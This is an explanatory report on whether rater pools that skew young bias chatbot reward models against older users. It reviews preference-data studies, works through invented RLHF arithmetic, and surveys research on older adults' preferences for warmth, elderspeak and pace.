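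Kyrychenko and colleagues found broad agreement between the age groups on affinity (pointing out shared interests or outlooks), compassion and respect. They counted a difference only when the odds in its favour were at least 100 to 1. The under-45s seemed to like compassion somewhat more, at odds of about 15 to 1, and curiosity more, at about 37 to 1. Neither result met that standard, but both are too uncertain to show that age makes no difference. The evidence of agreement is stronger for respect and affinity, where the estimated differences were close to zero.

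Older raters were more tolerant of personal stories but, if anything, slightly less keen on curiosity and compassion. This is some evidence against the idea that older people simply want a warmer chatbot. It is limited as evidence about older adults, though, because the dividing line was 45, which puts 46-year-olds in the older group.

The age comparison also used scores, but reward models usually learn from choices, and the two can give different results. Across all PRISM participants, toxic answers received lower scores on average, yet they were slightly more likely to score highest in their set once the other qualities were taken into account. An age difference in scores might therefore disappear or grow when a developer keeps only which answer scored highest.

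### Liking for a human-like tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, used PRISM to study how human an answer sounds, which is close to the question of personal stories. Their measure, HumT, uses an older language model, GPT-2, to compare how probable a text is after "he said" or "she said" with how probable it is after "it said". Texts that fit better after "he said" or "she said" get higher scores. "Hello!" scores high, and computer code scores low. Four people's judgements of a sample of texts broadly agreed with the measure.

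People generally preferred answers that sounded less human. In PRISM, the preferred answers were about 4% less human-like than the rejected ones on this measure, though greetings were an exception. Cheng and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between participants by age, gender, race or familiarity with language models.

This could be consistent with the finding about personal stories, even though a chatbot that talks about its own past sounds human. HumT combines many features, including pronouns, pleasantries and expressions of feeling, into a single measure of human-like tone. If younger people dislike personal stories more but like curiosity and compassion slightly more, those differences could cancel out in that measure, though nobody has tested this explanation.

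The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that older and younger people have the same taste. The overall preference for a less human tone was small, and detecting a difference between age groups in a small preference takes a lot of data. For now, developers have no good reason to assume that older users want a chatbot to sound either more or less human than younger users do.

### Politeness, offence and safety

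The labelling studies allow a closer look at older age bands. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited Americans through Prolific, which supported the study, and matched them to the population by age, sex and race. In one task, 262 people rated how offensive they found Reddit comments. In another, 506 people rated the politeness of work emails. Each person rated about 50 texts on a scale from 1 to 5.

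The table shows how much each age band's average rating differs from the youngest band's, after Pei and Jurgens adjusted for gender, race and education. A positive number means people in that band found the same texts more offensive, or more polite.

| Age band | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 0 (baseline) | 0 (baseline) |
| 25–29 | −0.19 | +0.29 |
| 30–34 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| 35–39 | −0.14 | +0.17 |
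| 40–44 | −0.04 | +0.14 |
| 45–49 | −0.09 | +0.30 |
| 50–54 | −0.14 | +0.31 |
| 54–59 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| 60–64 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Over 65 | +0.12 | +0.21 |

People over 60 found the Reddit comments more offensive than middle-aged people did. Pei and Jurgens suggest that the older raters may be more sensitive to offensive language or less used to how people write on Reddit. The difference was larger at 60–64 than over 65, so it doesn't grow steadily with age. In the politeness ratings, the youngest band stands out instead. People over 65 gave much the same ratings as people in their late fifties, and lower ratings than people aged 25–29.

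Pei and Jurgens report these differences as statistically significant in most bands, but their calculation probably overstates the certainty. It adjusts for some texts being more offensive than others, but they describe no similar adjustment for raters, some of whom find nearly everything offensive. Fifty ratings from one such person provide much less information about an age group than one rating from each of fifty people.

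A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The offensiveness task had about 25 raters per age band. If raters' individual averages have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between two bands has a standard error (typical random error) of 0.6 × √(2/25), or about 0.17. Pei and Jurgens give standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05. With a standard error of 0.17, the difference of 0.12 for people over 65 could easily be chance, and even the 0.31 for those aged 60–64 would be borderline. The conclusion doesn't depend on the assumed 0.6 being exact.

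Differences like these are unlikely to mean that older raters read less carefully. Pei and Jurgens also had 459 people answer questions about short passages. Those over 65 did about as well as those aged 18–25, and those aged 40–59 did best.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has a better design for comparing raters, because 123 Americans each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. The conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers kept the ratings of the 104 people whose work met their standards. The oldest group, Generation X and older, had 27 people.

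Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, give an example from these data in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user gets back. Among raters in Generation X or older, 67% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 55% in Generation Z, the youngest group. One group had 27 people and the other 49, so chance alone would often produce a gap of about 12 percentage points. The gap by race was much larger, with 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters calling the conversation unsafe.

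Homan and colleagues also analysed a larger set of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, and concluded that age, gender and race or ethnicity influence safety judgements in combination, so the effect of one can depend on the others. An average for all older raters could hide opposite differences among older women and older men, for example. The oldest group that rated every conversation had only 27 people, so researchers can't divide it much further.

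### Group averages and individual raters

If age affects judgements, knowing a rater's age might help to predict their ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this using about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people in five datasets. These were the offensiveness and politeness ratings from Pei and Jurgens, the safety ratings from DICES, and two sets of tweet ratings, one for how intimate a tweet was and one for whether it was positive or negative.

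The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how a particular person rated a particular text. One version received only the text. Another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education. A third received the text and an identification number for the rater instead of these details, so it could learn each person's habits from their other ratings.

When the model was trained on other ratings by the same people, their personal details improved its predictions slightly, and their identification numbers improved them much more. Using both brought no meaningful improvement over the identification numbers alone. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, personal details made almost no difference.

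Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the details had helped with familiar raters mainly when a rater's combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data. When many raters shared a combination, the gains were small or inconsistent. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. The model had mostly learned to recognise individuals, and had learned little about how people of a certain age or background judge.

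Orlikowski and colleagues tested age only together with three other demographic details, so there is no separate result for age. But if all four together barely help predict new raters' ratings, age alone is unlikely to help much. The result may depend on the data and the method. They point to an earlier experiment by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographic details predicted ratings better than identification numbers did.

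Poor prediction of individuals can go together with a large difference between groups. Take 1,000 adults, 230 of them aged 65 or over, who choose between a short list and a longer answer about the painful knee:

| | Prefer the list | Prefer the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 770 younger adults | 462 (60%) | 308 (40%) |
| 230 older adults | 92 (40%) | 138 (60%) |

Most younger people chose the list, and most older people chose the longer answer. If ages are unknown, the best way to predict each person's choice is to guess the list for everyone, which is right 554 times, or 55% of the time. If ages are known, guessing the list for younger people and the longer answer for older people is right 462 + 138 = 600 times, or 60%. Knowing age therefore improves accuracy by less than five percentage points, even though the groups differ by 20.

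Age can even be useless for guessing a person's preference while the difference between age groups stays the same size. If 75% of younger adults and 55% of older adults prefer the list, the best guess for anyone in either group is that they prefer the list.

Age is a poor guide to what any one person will prefer, because people of the same age disagree with one another. In a large group, much of this disagreement averages out. If 60% of older adults prefer the longer answer, a random sample of 100 of them will have a majority for it about 97% of the time. A developer can therefore use a large random sample to find out reliably what most older adults prefer.

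The findings of Orlikowski and colleagues therefore don't show that the age of a rater pool is unimportant, but they do count against two shortcuts. One is to personalise a chatbot by assuming that an 80-year-old wants what most 80-year-olds want. The user's own past choices would be a better guide. The other is to tell a language model to judge as a 70-year-old, which would be a doubtful substitute for asking people of 70. When Orlikowski and colleagues gave a model the personal details without training it on the ratings, it predicted individuals' ratings poorly.

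### A more direct test

None of these studies settles whether people over 65 would choose differently between the answers used to train a chatbot. HUMAINE comes closest, but its participants chose different topics and its oldest age group begins at 55. PRISM's age comparison splits people at 45. Pei and Jurgens had a separate group for people over 65, but they rated emails and Reddit comments.

A more direct test would have people in several age bands, at least two of them above 65, judge the same pairs of answers to the same prompts. Half the prompts could come from older people and half from younger ones. If the age groups disagreed about the same answers, the difference would come from the raters rather than the topics. If they agreed on each answer but one chatbot did better on the older people's prompts, the developer would need different prompts more than different raters. Recording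 how often participants use chatbots would help separate the effect of age from that of experience.

The test would need more older participants than most of the studies here had. Suppose 65% of younger raters and 55% of older raters prefer one answer to another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference for a single pair of answers, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 375 people in each group. They could use fewer people if they tested many pairs and looked for a pattern across them, such as a preference for longer answers. But they would still need enough people to be sure that the pattern was typical of the age group and didn't come from just a few of its members.

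## How a young rater pool shapes a reward model

When older and younger raters disagree about an answer, the reward model still gives it a single score. An invented example shows what that score would be and what happens when a developer tunes a language model on it.

### Two groups and one score

In this example, raters compare two answers to the question about a knee that hurts on the stairs. Answer A is brisk, and answer B goes through the problem step by step. Younger raters prefer A 70% of the time, and older raters prefer it 20% of the time. These figures are invented, and real age groups are probably much closer together on most questions.

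If older raters make a fraction q of the comparisons, the pool prefers A this often:

0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q = 0.7 − 0.5q

If 5% of raters are older adults, the pool prefers A 67.5% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a score gap of log(0.675/0.325), or 0.73. If 25% are older adults, slightly more than their share of American adults, the pool prefers A 57.5% of the time and the gap is 0.30.

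Having five times as many older raters cuts A's lead by more than half, but A still leads. B overtakes it only when older raters make more than 40% of the comparisons. A developer could therefore recruit raters in proportion to the population and still get a reward model that favours the brisk answer.

Proportional recruitment matters more when younger raters are nearly split. If a share y of younger raters and a smaller share o of older raters prefer A, the tipping point is:

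q = (y − 0.5) / (y − o)

If 55% of younger raters and 20% of older raters prefer A, the pool splits evenly when older raters make up 0.05/0.35, or about 14%, of it. A pool with 5% older raters then favours A, and a proportional American pool, with 23%, favours B. If 20% of older raters prefer A, the proportional pool favours B whenever fewer than about 59% of younger raters prefer A.

The score gap of 0.30 implies that anyone picks A 57.5% of the time, which is 12.5 points too low for younger people and 37.5 points too high for older people. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same mix of people would only make the 57.5% estimate more precise. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives a general proof that training with a single reward model cannot represent diverse preferences.

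As a partial exception, a reward model can score answers differently when the prompt hints at the user's age, for example by mentioning a pension, because the prompt is part of its input. But it can learn older people's preferences this way only if older raters tend to judge those prompts. If a developer assigns prompts to raters at random, a prompt's wording is unrelated to who judged it.

### How tuning widens a small lead

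Tuning multiplies the model's starting odds of writing A instead of B by exp(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose β is 0.1 and the original model was equally likely to write either answer. A gap of 0.73 then gives odds of about 1,500 to 1, so the tuned model writes A about 99.9% of the time. A gap of 0.30 gives odds of about 20 to 1, or 95%.

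The last two columns of the table show how often users would get the answer they prefer, assuming users of each age share the tastes of raters that age.

| Older raters | Pool prefers A | Score gap | Tuned model writes A | Younger users get their preference | Older users get their preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | 99.98% | 70% | 20% |
| 5% | 67.5% | 0.73 | 99.9% | 70% | 20% |
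| 25% | 57.5% | 0.30 | 95% | 68% | 23% |
| 35% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 73% | 59% | 36% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% | 35% | 73% |

Raising the share of older raters from 5% to 25% improves older users' chances of getting the answer they prefer by only three percentage points. Near the tipping point, a small change in the pool has a large effect. A pool that was half older raters would serve older users well, but younger users would get the answer they prefer only 35% of the time.

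The lead widens because a β of 0.1 raises the pool's odds to the tenth power. At a β of 1, again with equal starting odds, the model would write A 57.5% of the time, matching the split in the pool. Older users would then get their preferred answer about 46% of the time and younger users 53%. Even that model would choose between the two answers by chance, regardless of who was asking.

Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the tuned model virtually disregards what a minority prefers. They trace the problem to the penalty for departing from the starting model. A heavier penalty doesn't fix this, because it ties the tuned model more closely to what the starting model wrote. If the starting model chooses A over B 90% of the time and the rater pool is evenly split, the two get equal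 scores and the tuned model still chooses A 90% of the time, regardless of the penalty's weight (β).

The starting model can have its own age skew. If a young workforce writes brisk example answers for it to imitate, a more balanced group of raters then has to overcome the model's tendency to be brisk.

These percentages are for a model trained all the way to the formula's end point. Developers often stop training earlier, so a real model would probably be less one-sided. The same arithmetic applies to direct tuning.

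### How other answers change the ranking

When the data includes more than two answers, the reward model can even rank B above A when most of the pool prefers A to B. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain why in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects a choice but doesn't appear in the data, such as who the rater was. They proved that, with hidden context, a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by Borda count, a voting method that in preference data amounts to ranking each answer by its average win rate against the others.

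If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, an answer with a higher score also has more actual wins. At the best fit, changing an answer's score cannot improve the predictions, so its predicted wins against all the other answers must add up to its actual wins. The higher-scoring of two answers has better predicted odds against every opponent, so it has more predicted wins in total and therefore more actual ones.

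Adding a third answer to the invented example shows how this affects older raters. Answer C is a full page with background on how the knee works. Younger raters hardly ever choose it. Older raters like it less than B but more than A.

| Comparison | Younger raters | Older raters | Pool with 35% older raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 20% | 52.5% |
| A over C | 95% | 33% | 73% |
| B over C | 90% | 67% | 82% |

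A wins 63% of its comparisons on average, and B wins 65% (47.5% against A and 82% against C). The reward model therefore scores B higher, even though 52.5% of the pool prefers A to B. Including C in the data lowers the share of older raters needed for B to score higher from 40% to just under a third.

The tipping point would instead rise above 40% if C were a one-line answer that younger raters ranked between A and B and older raters almost never chose. Whoever selects the answers for comparison can therefore influence which group's preferences prevail, probably without knowing it.

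In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) found a related weakness. They compared the average satisfaction a tuned model gives its users with the best average any model could achieve. For RLHF and direct tuning, the best average can in the worst case exceed the tuned model's by an unlimited factor, depending on which pairs raters compare. This mathematical worst case doesn't show how badly an ordinary model performs.

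Real preference data are also less complete than the Borda proof assumes. Raters compare each answer with one or a few others, so the reward model has to estimate the remaining comparisons from features that answers share, such as length or tone.

### Ties, filters and missing prompts

So far, every older rater's choice has counted. In practice, some choices never reach the reward model.

Developers who use the basic Bradley–Terry formula often discard ties. In HUMAINE, the chatbot comparison by Petrova and colleagues, older participants called slightly more ties than younger ones. At those rates, discarding ties would reduce older raters' share of the comparisons only slightly, from 25% to about 24% for overall judgements and 23% for core task performance.

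The loss is larger when one group is indifferent to something the other group cares about. For example, one of two answers about the knee might include a table of exercises. Among younger raters, 60% prefer the answer with the table, 20% prefer the one without and 20% call a tie. Among older raters, 10% prefer the table, 10% prefer no table and 80% call a tie. If older raters are 25% of the pool, they supply only 8% of the comparisons left after the developer discards ties. The answer with the table wins 73% of those comparisons, which gives a score gap of 1.0. Counting each tie as half a win for both answers would give a gap of 0.62.

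This does older users little harm if they don't mind the table, but it does more if older raters rated the answers as tied because neither dealt with their question.

Filtering raters by how often they agree with the majority can remove far more. Suppose each rater judges 100 comparisons. On 80 of them, age makes no difference and raters pick the majority's choice 80% of the time. The other 20 are like the choice between A and B, where younger raters side with the majority 70% of the time and older raters 20%. On average, younger raters agree with the majority 78 times and older raters 68 times. If the developer drops everyone who agrees fewer than 75 times, it loses about 95% of the older raters and 20% of the younger ones. A pool that began with 25% older raters ends with 2%, although the older raters were just as careful on the 80 comparisons where age made no difference.

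Disagreement can also disappear when several people judge the same comparison. Coyne distinguishes between giving the reward model a single verdict and the percentage of raters who chose each answer. With 25% older raters and three people per comparison, A would win the majority verdict 61% of the time, up from 57.5%. If the developer kept only the comparisons on which all three agreed, A would win 71% of them, and the score gap would triple from 0.30 to 0.91.

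Coyne argues that a single verdict makes sense when raters stand in for the designer. If the aim is to learn what a community thinks, he prefers percentages, because the spread of opinion is part of what the designer wants to know. He also discusses the defence of majority rule that people who lose one vote have a chance to win others. That defence is weak for differences in style, because if older people are outvoted on how brisk a response should be, they are outvoted in the same way on thousands of prompts.

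Finally, some prompts never enter the data. A young pool may not write anything like an older person's question, "My husband has moved into a care home. How do I take over the bills he always paid?" The reward model will still score answers to it, based on what it learned from other prompts. If those were mostly quick factual questions, raters of every age may have preferred brief answers. The reward model could then score a brief answer about the bills higher, even if people of 25 and 75 would both want step-by-step instructions. Adding older raters wouldn't help if they judged the same quick questions, but adding a modest number of prompts like this one might, since the reward model could learn that they need a different kind of answer.

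Reward models are known to carry general preferences from one prompt to another. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which reward models overvalued long answers and list-like formats, which led tuned models to produce more of both. A real model may therefore write too much, unlike the brisk model in the example.

### Reward models and survey opinions

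The most direct experiment would train one reward model on younger raters' judgments and another on older raters' judgments, using the same prompts and answers. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Researchers have instead tested finished reward models to see whose views they fit.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, Elle had each model score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these percentages with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, including four age groups.

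One question is whether robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years, with four answers from "definitely happen" to "definitely not happen". Suppose a reward model's scores for these answers convert to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, in that order, and older people's answers split 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. Elle's measure is based on how far the percentages would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. Here the average move is half a step out of a possible three, so the fit is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match.

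Overall fit to people's preferences varied mainly by reward model, but the order of the groups was more consistent across models. People aged 65 or over had the worst fit of the four age groups, ranking 49th of all 60 groups by average rank. Those aged 30 to 49 came 11th, those 18 to 29 came 28th and those 50 to 64 came 33rd.

The seven models largely agreed about which age groups they fitted best. Their rankings of the four groups had an average correlation of 0.8, which is the correlation between two rankings that are identical except that two neighbouring groups swap places.

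This agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. Three of the models came from OpenAssistant, whose surveyed volunteers were mostly young. Another model, UltraRM, produced a ranking of the 60 groups that was almost unrelated to the other six models' rankings. Its correlations with them ranged from −0.08 to 0.16, while the other six correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.99.

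A reward model can also fit older adults poorly without favoring young people's views. Very liberal and very conservative people ranked near the bottom, at 58th and 55th, while moderates ranked 27th. A reward model that spreads its percentages fairly evenly across answers will fit any group with firm opinions badly, whatever those opinions are. Older adults could rank low because their answers are more concentrated. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are, and they may be small.

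Elle got different results with PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbots' answers. The correlation between the models' age rankings fell to 0.37, and the fit appears to have been poorest among people aged 18 to 24, followed by those aged 55 to 64 and over 65. In both datasets, the fit was best among people in the middle of adult life.

PRISM is more relevant to AI assistants, because people's views on robots and jobs don't show whether they want a brisk answer about their knee. The seven reward models are also old, all from work published in 2023. Elle did not train language models with them to see whether the differences carried over to those models.

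### Agreement with users' own choices

Li and colleagues tested nine newer reward models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, on the choices PRISM participants had made. They measured the agreement rate, which is the share of answer pairs where the reward model and the participant gave the same answer the higher score. For each reward model, they calculated the gap between the age groups with the highest and lowest agreement rates.

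The gap ranged from 1.0 to 5.4 percentage points, averaged 3.7, and was statistically significant for eight of the nine reward models. Those tests probably overstate the certainty, because each participant supplied many pairs. The eight results are also not independent, because they come from the same participants. The gap doesn't show which age group had the lowest agreement, and it would be just as large if that group were the youngest users.

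In the invented example, a reward model that always scored A above B would agree with 70% of younger people's choices and 20% of older people's, a gap of 50 points. If one comparison in ten were like that and age made no difference to the rest, the overall gap would be five points, near the top of the range that Li and colleagues found. Severe disagreements between age groups are therefore probably uncommon among PRISM's prompts, or most disagreements are mild. The average gap could still be small even if the reward models served older people badly on a few topics.

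Preference data seem to affect the age gap. Two reward models, RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, were built from the same language model but trained on different preference data, and their age gaps were 5.1 and 3.1 points. The raters' ages could be one reason, but the datasets may also differ in their prompts, their answers and how people or models judged them. Li and colleagues suggest that uneven groups of raters contribute to the gaps they found between demographic groups, but acknowledge that ordinary preference data don't include raters' demographic groups.

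PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so a reward model could agree less often with people over 65 because it learned from younger raters or because its training data contained few questions like theirs. Li and colleagues also looked at what participants said they valued in an answer, such as creativity or safety. People under 24 and people over 55 were among the groups that diverged most. This fits Elle's results, which were best for people in the middle of adult life, and suggests that a reward model could serve both the youngest and the oldest adults less well.

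### Simulated older people

In another test, Li and colleagues asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each age group would, then scored the answers with reward models. Answers written as someone aged 25 to 34 scored highest on average, at −5.37. Those written as someone over 65 averaged −5.58, and those for ages 55 to 64 scored lowest, at −5.64.

The reward model scores the 25–34 voice about 0.22 higher than the 65+ voice. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies a 55% chance that a rater would prefer the younger voice in a single pair of answers. Tuning with a β of 0.1 from equal starting odds would lead a model to favor the younger voice about 90% of the time. But the difference between age groups only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and the older voice is a language model's imitation of a 70-year-old. A low score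 could mean that the reward model undervalues older people's views or that the imitation is clumsy.

In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün simulated 5,000 "villagers" with ages, incomes, education levels and personalities drawn from American statistics. Each villager chose between answers about ten everyday problems, such as money worries and difficult relationships. The researchers tuned Llama 3 8B directly on the resulting 50,000 choices. A language model then rated from 0 to 1 how closely answers from before and after tuning matched what each villager wanted.

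Age did not predict how much a villager gained from tuning (p = 0.16). More educated villagers did gain slightly more, especially on relationship problems. The type of problem mattered much more. Tuning helped considerably less with social problems than with financial ones.

The result for age is weak evidence that older people lose nothing. The villagers' ages matched the census, so the experiment did not test a pool with too few older people. Llama 3 also made the villagers' choices, was the model being tuned, and served as the judge. Berber and Oğuztüzün repeated the judging with villagers' profiles removed or shuffled, and the pattern for education remained, but this check cannot show whether a simulated 75-year-old chooses as a real one would. If Llama 3 gave villagers of all ages much the same tastes, there was no age difference in preferences for tuning to get wrong. This is a serious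 possibility, because Orlikowski and colleagues found that a language model predicts people's ratings poorly from their demographic details.

### When a language model does the judging

Developers who replace human raters with AI feedback have no rater ages to count, but the judging model may still match the preferences of some age groups better than others. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced the survey questions that Elle later used, put them to language models, and found that people over 65 were among the groups whose opinions the models reflected poorly. Those models are several generations old, and the questions were about public affairs, so the finding is only a reason to check current AI judges.

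Two of the reward models that Elle tested, Starling and UltraRM, were trained at least partly on GPT-4's judgements. Starling ranked the 60 groups much as the models trained on human choices did, but UltraRM ranked them quite differently. AI feedback therefore doesn't seem to produce one typical pattern, even when the same model does much of the judging. One of the nine reward models that Li and colleagues tested, RISE-Judge, is a language model trained to judge answers. Its agreement with users varied by 2.8 percentage points across age groups, which is within the range for the other eight.

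None of this shows which age group's choices an AI judge most resembles. To find out, researchers would have to compare its choices with those of people in several age groups, including people over 65, on the same pairs of answers.

AI feedback could also amplify an existing skew. A human pool with 25% older raters picks A over B 57.5% of the time, and the 42.5% of choices that go to B limit the score gap to 0.30. Suppose the developer tunes a model on that gap, as in the earlier example, and then uses it to judge answers for the next model. If it picks A as often as it writes A, it will pick A 95% of the time. A reward model trained on those choices will have a score gap of 3.0, ten times the gap from the human raters.

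## What older users want in tone, pace, autonomy and topics

Adding older raters to a pool helps only if the answers they compare differ in ways they care about. A designer therefore needs some idea of what older users want before choosing which answers to show raters.

Most of the studies included only older adults, so they can help a designer decide what to offer, but they can't show that older people want something different from younger people. Many also used voice assistants or companion chatbots, so their findings may not apply to written answers.

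### Warmth and human-likeness

Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design built Ami Chat, a chatbot meant to keep older people company. Users speak to it instead of typing, and its cartoon avatar, a Singaporean woman, answers aloud in short, colloquial phrases. Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’* describes a study in which 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried the chatbot and answered questions about it. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, adds that the participants came from active ageing centres in Singapore, averaged about 73 years old and each talked with Ami Chat for about 20 minutes.

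Practical matters such as ease of use, together with health and attitudes to technology, explained 26% of the variation in people's willingness to use the chatbot. Their impressions of it as a conversation partner explained another 27%. Willingness rose with closeness, meaning how much the exchange felt like talking to a friend (coefficient 0.99), and with authenticity, meaning how genuine and responsive the chatbot seemed (0.68). Perceived human-likeness had a coefficient of −0.34.

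Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports only that people who found Ami Chat more human-like were less willing to use it, but Asia Research News specifies that the researchers had accounted for closeness. That last figure therefore compares people who felt equally close to the chatbot. Someone who finds a chatbot more human may also feel closer to it. If the two measures use the same scale, a person who rates it one point higher on human-likeness and half a point higher on closeness would be more willing to use it, by 0.5 × 0.99 − 0.34, or about 0.15 points.

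The researchers looked for indirect effects of this kind and found that authenticity raised willingness partly through closeness. They found no such effect for human-likeness, but with 140 people they could have missed a modest one.

Everyone also used the same version of Ami Chat, so the study compared people's impressions of one chatbot. People who were keen from the start may have rated the conversation as closer for that reason. *Older Adults' Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, also linked closeness to willingness, but it had the same design and only 32 participants. Neither study included younger people, and Cheng and colleagues found that people in general slightly preferred less human-like text, so a dislike of human-like chatbots may have little to do with age.

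Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) did vary the wording in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*. They recruited 140 Americans through Prolific, with an average age of 66, and showed them illustrated stories about Arthur, an older man who lives alone. A voice assistant called Robin gives Arthur reminders and warnings and explains the reason for each. Each participant heard Robin speak in one of four styles, all citing the same facts.

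When Robin reminded Arthur to take out the rubbish, the warm version ended, "I thought a reminder now might be helpful." The blunt version told him to take it out now. The talkative version said this was the perfect time to do it, and the reserved version gave only the facts.

Participants rated the warm version higher than the blunt one on six of seven measures, including trust, likeability and willingness to adopt the assistant. On those six, a randomly chosen person from the warm group had a 65–69% chance of giving a higher rating than one from the blunt group, counting ties as half. Participants rated the two versions about equally intelligent, but so many gave top marks that a small difference would have been hard to see. Mathur and colleagues found no reliable difference between the talkative and reserved versions on any measure.

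These results show that older adults dislike curtness, but not that they prefer extra warmth, because the experiment had no neutral version. In *Who wants to be nagged by AI?*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) found that agreeable older people marked down blunt assistants more heavily than others did.

Preferences can also change with use, so a rater who compares two answers once gives only a first impression. For a master's thesis at the University of Virginia, Shahid had older adults keep diaries about a companion chatbot with different personalities. Participants could tell the personalities apart, and they varied in which they preferred, over both short and long periods.

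Side-by-side comparisons of written answers can capture the difference between polite and blunt wording, because it is in the text. Closeness is harder to capture, since it depends on how a chatbot responds to what someone has already said. GPT-5 wrote all four of Robin's styles when the researchers told it to, so it can produce a warm tone, but that doesn't show what tone a model takes with an older person who hasn't asked for one.

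### Elderspeak

Warmth can easily become condescending, as it does in elderspeak, a simplified, over-familiar way of talking to older people. García (2026), in *The two faces of elderspeak*, gives the example of a carer who says, "Okay sweetheart, we're going to put our sweater on now, aren't we?" The sentence contains a term of endearment, "we" in place of "you" and a question that expects agreement. Elderspeak also tends to use short words, repetition, slow speech and exaggerated intonation.

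In several studies, older adults called elderspeak patronising, disrespectful and controlling. *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients* also links it to lower self-esteem. García cites research in which elderspeak doubled the likelihood that people with dementia would resist care.

Some features of elderspeak are still useful. Shorter sentences can make instructions easier to follow, and repetition and fuller explanations can improve understanding. *Understanding Elderspeak* (Shaw, Gordon and Williams, 2020) reviewed 83 articles and found that researchers disagreed about whether elderspeak helps comprehension, partly because they defined it differently.

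García thinks listeners react to the combination of features. In his account, short sentences in a normal voice come across as help with the task, but in a sing-song voice they suggest that the listener is incapable. This is a problem for developers who train a voice assistant on ratings of written answers. Raters can see "sweetheart" on the page but can't hear intonation, so they might approve an answer in short, plain sentences that would sound condescending when spoken.

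*Warm but Redundant?* (2026) reports two experiments in China, one with 473 older adults and one with 914 people from the general population, in which a voice chatbot corrected false beliefs about health. Elderspeak made the chatbot seem warmer and strengthened the emotional connection, but it made the information seem more redundant, which weakened the correction. The reported results don't compare older and younger people.

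If the finding holds up, it matters for preference data from raters of any age. A rater who enjoys the warmer answer may choose it even though it does less to correct the mistake. The reward model would then learn to score elderspeak higher on the questions where it did some harm.

In those experiments the researchers decided when the chatbot would use elderspeak, so the results don't show whether models use it without being instructed to. *A comparative study of age-related stereotypes* (Hong and Choi, 2026) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model consistently described older adults as having fewer ambitions and goals. This is concerning, but a model that stereotypes a group can still address its members respectfully. A more direct test would be to send a model the same question with different stated user ages, then count the terms of endearment, uses of "we" for "you" and needless simplifications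 in its replies.

### Pace

Comparisons of reply speed across age groups only partly support designers' common assumption that older people want everything slower. Researchers have compared few other aspects of pace this way.

*The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience* describes an experiment in Taiwan in which 83 older and 77 younger adults chatted for five days with four characters, all run by an early version of GPT-3. Some participants got instant replies and others got delayed ones. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

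| | Satisfaction, instant | Satisfaction, delayed | Intention to use, instant | Intention to use, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults | 3.89 | 4.20 | 4.73 | 4.64 |
| Younger adults | 4.11 | 3.29 | 4.33 | 3.43 |

In *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience*, younger people disliked waiting for a chatbot's replies, while older people's ratings barely changed. Older people's satisfaction was 0.31 points higher with delayed replies, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.30, so chance could easily explain it, and their intention to use the chatbot was slightly lower. The paper interprets the results as a preference for delay among older adults, but the figures support a more modest conclusion, that the wait didn't much bother them.

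The older participants also gave higher ratings overall, averaging 4.69 for intention to use, compared with 3.78 for the younger ones. In a dataset of scores, this could make them seem to like everything. Having them choose between two answers removes this effect.

Research on hearing and comprehension gives firmer support for slowing speech. Mathur and colleagues cite several studies in which older adults understood less as speech got faster, so they slowed Robin's voice by 10%. They avoided going much slower because unnaturally slow speech can seem patronising. Every participant heard the same speed, so the experiment didn't test whether 10% was a good choice.

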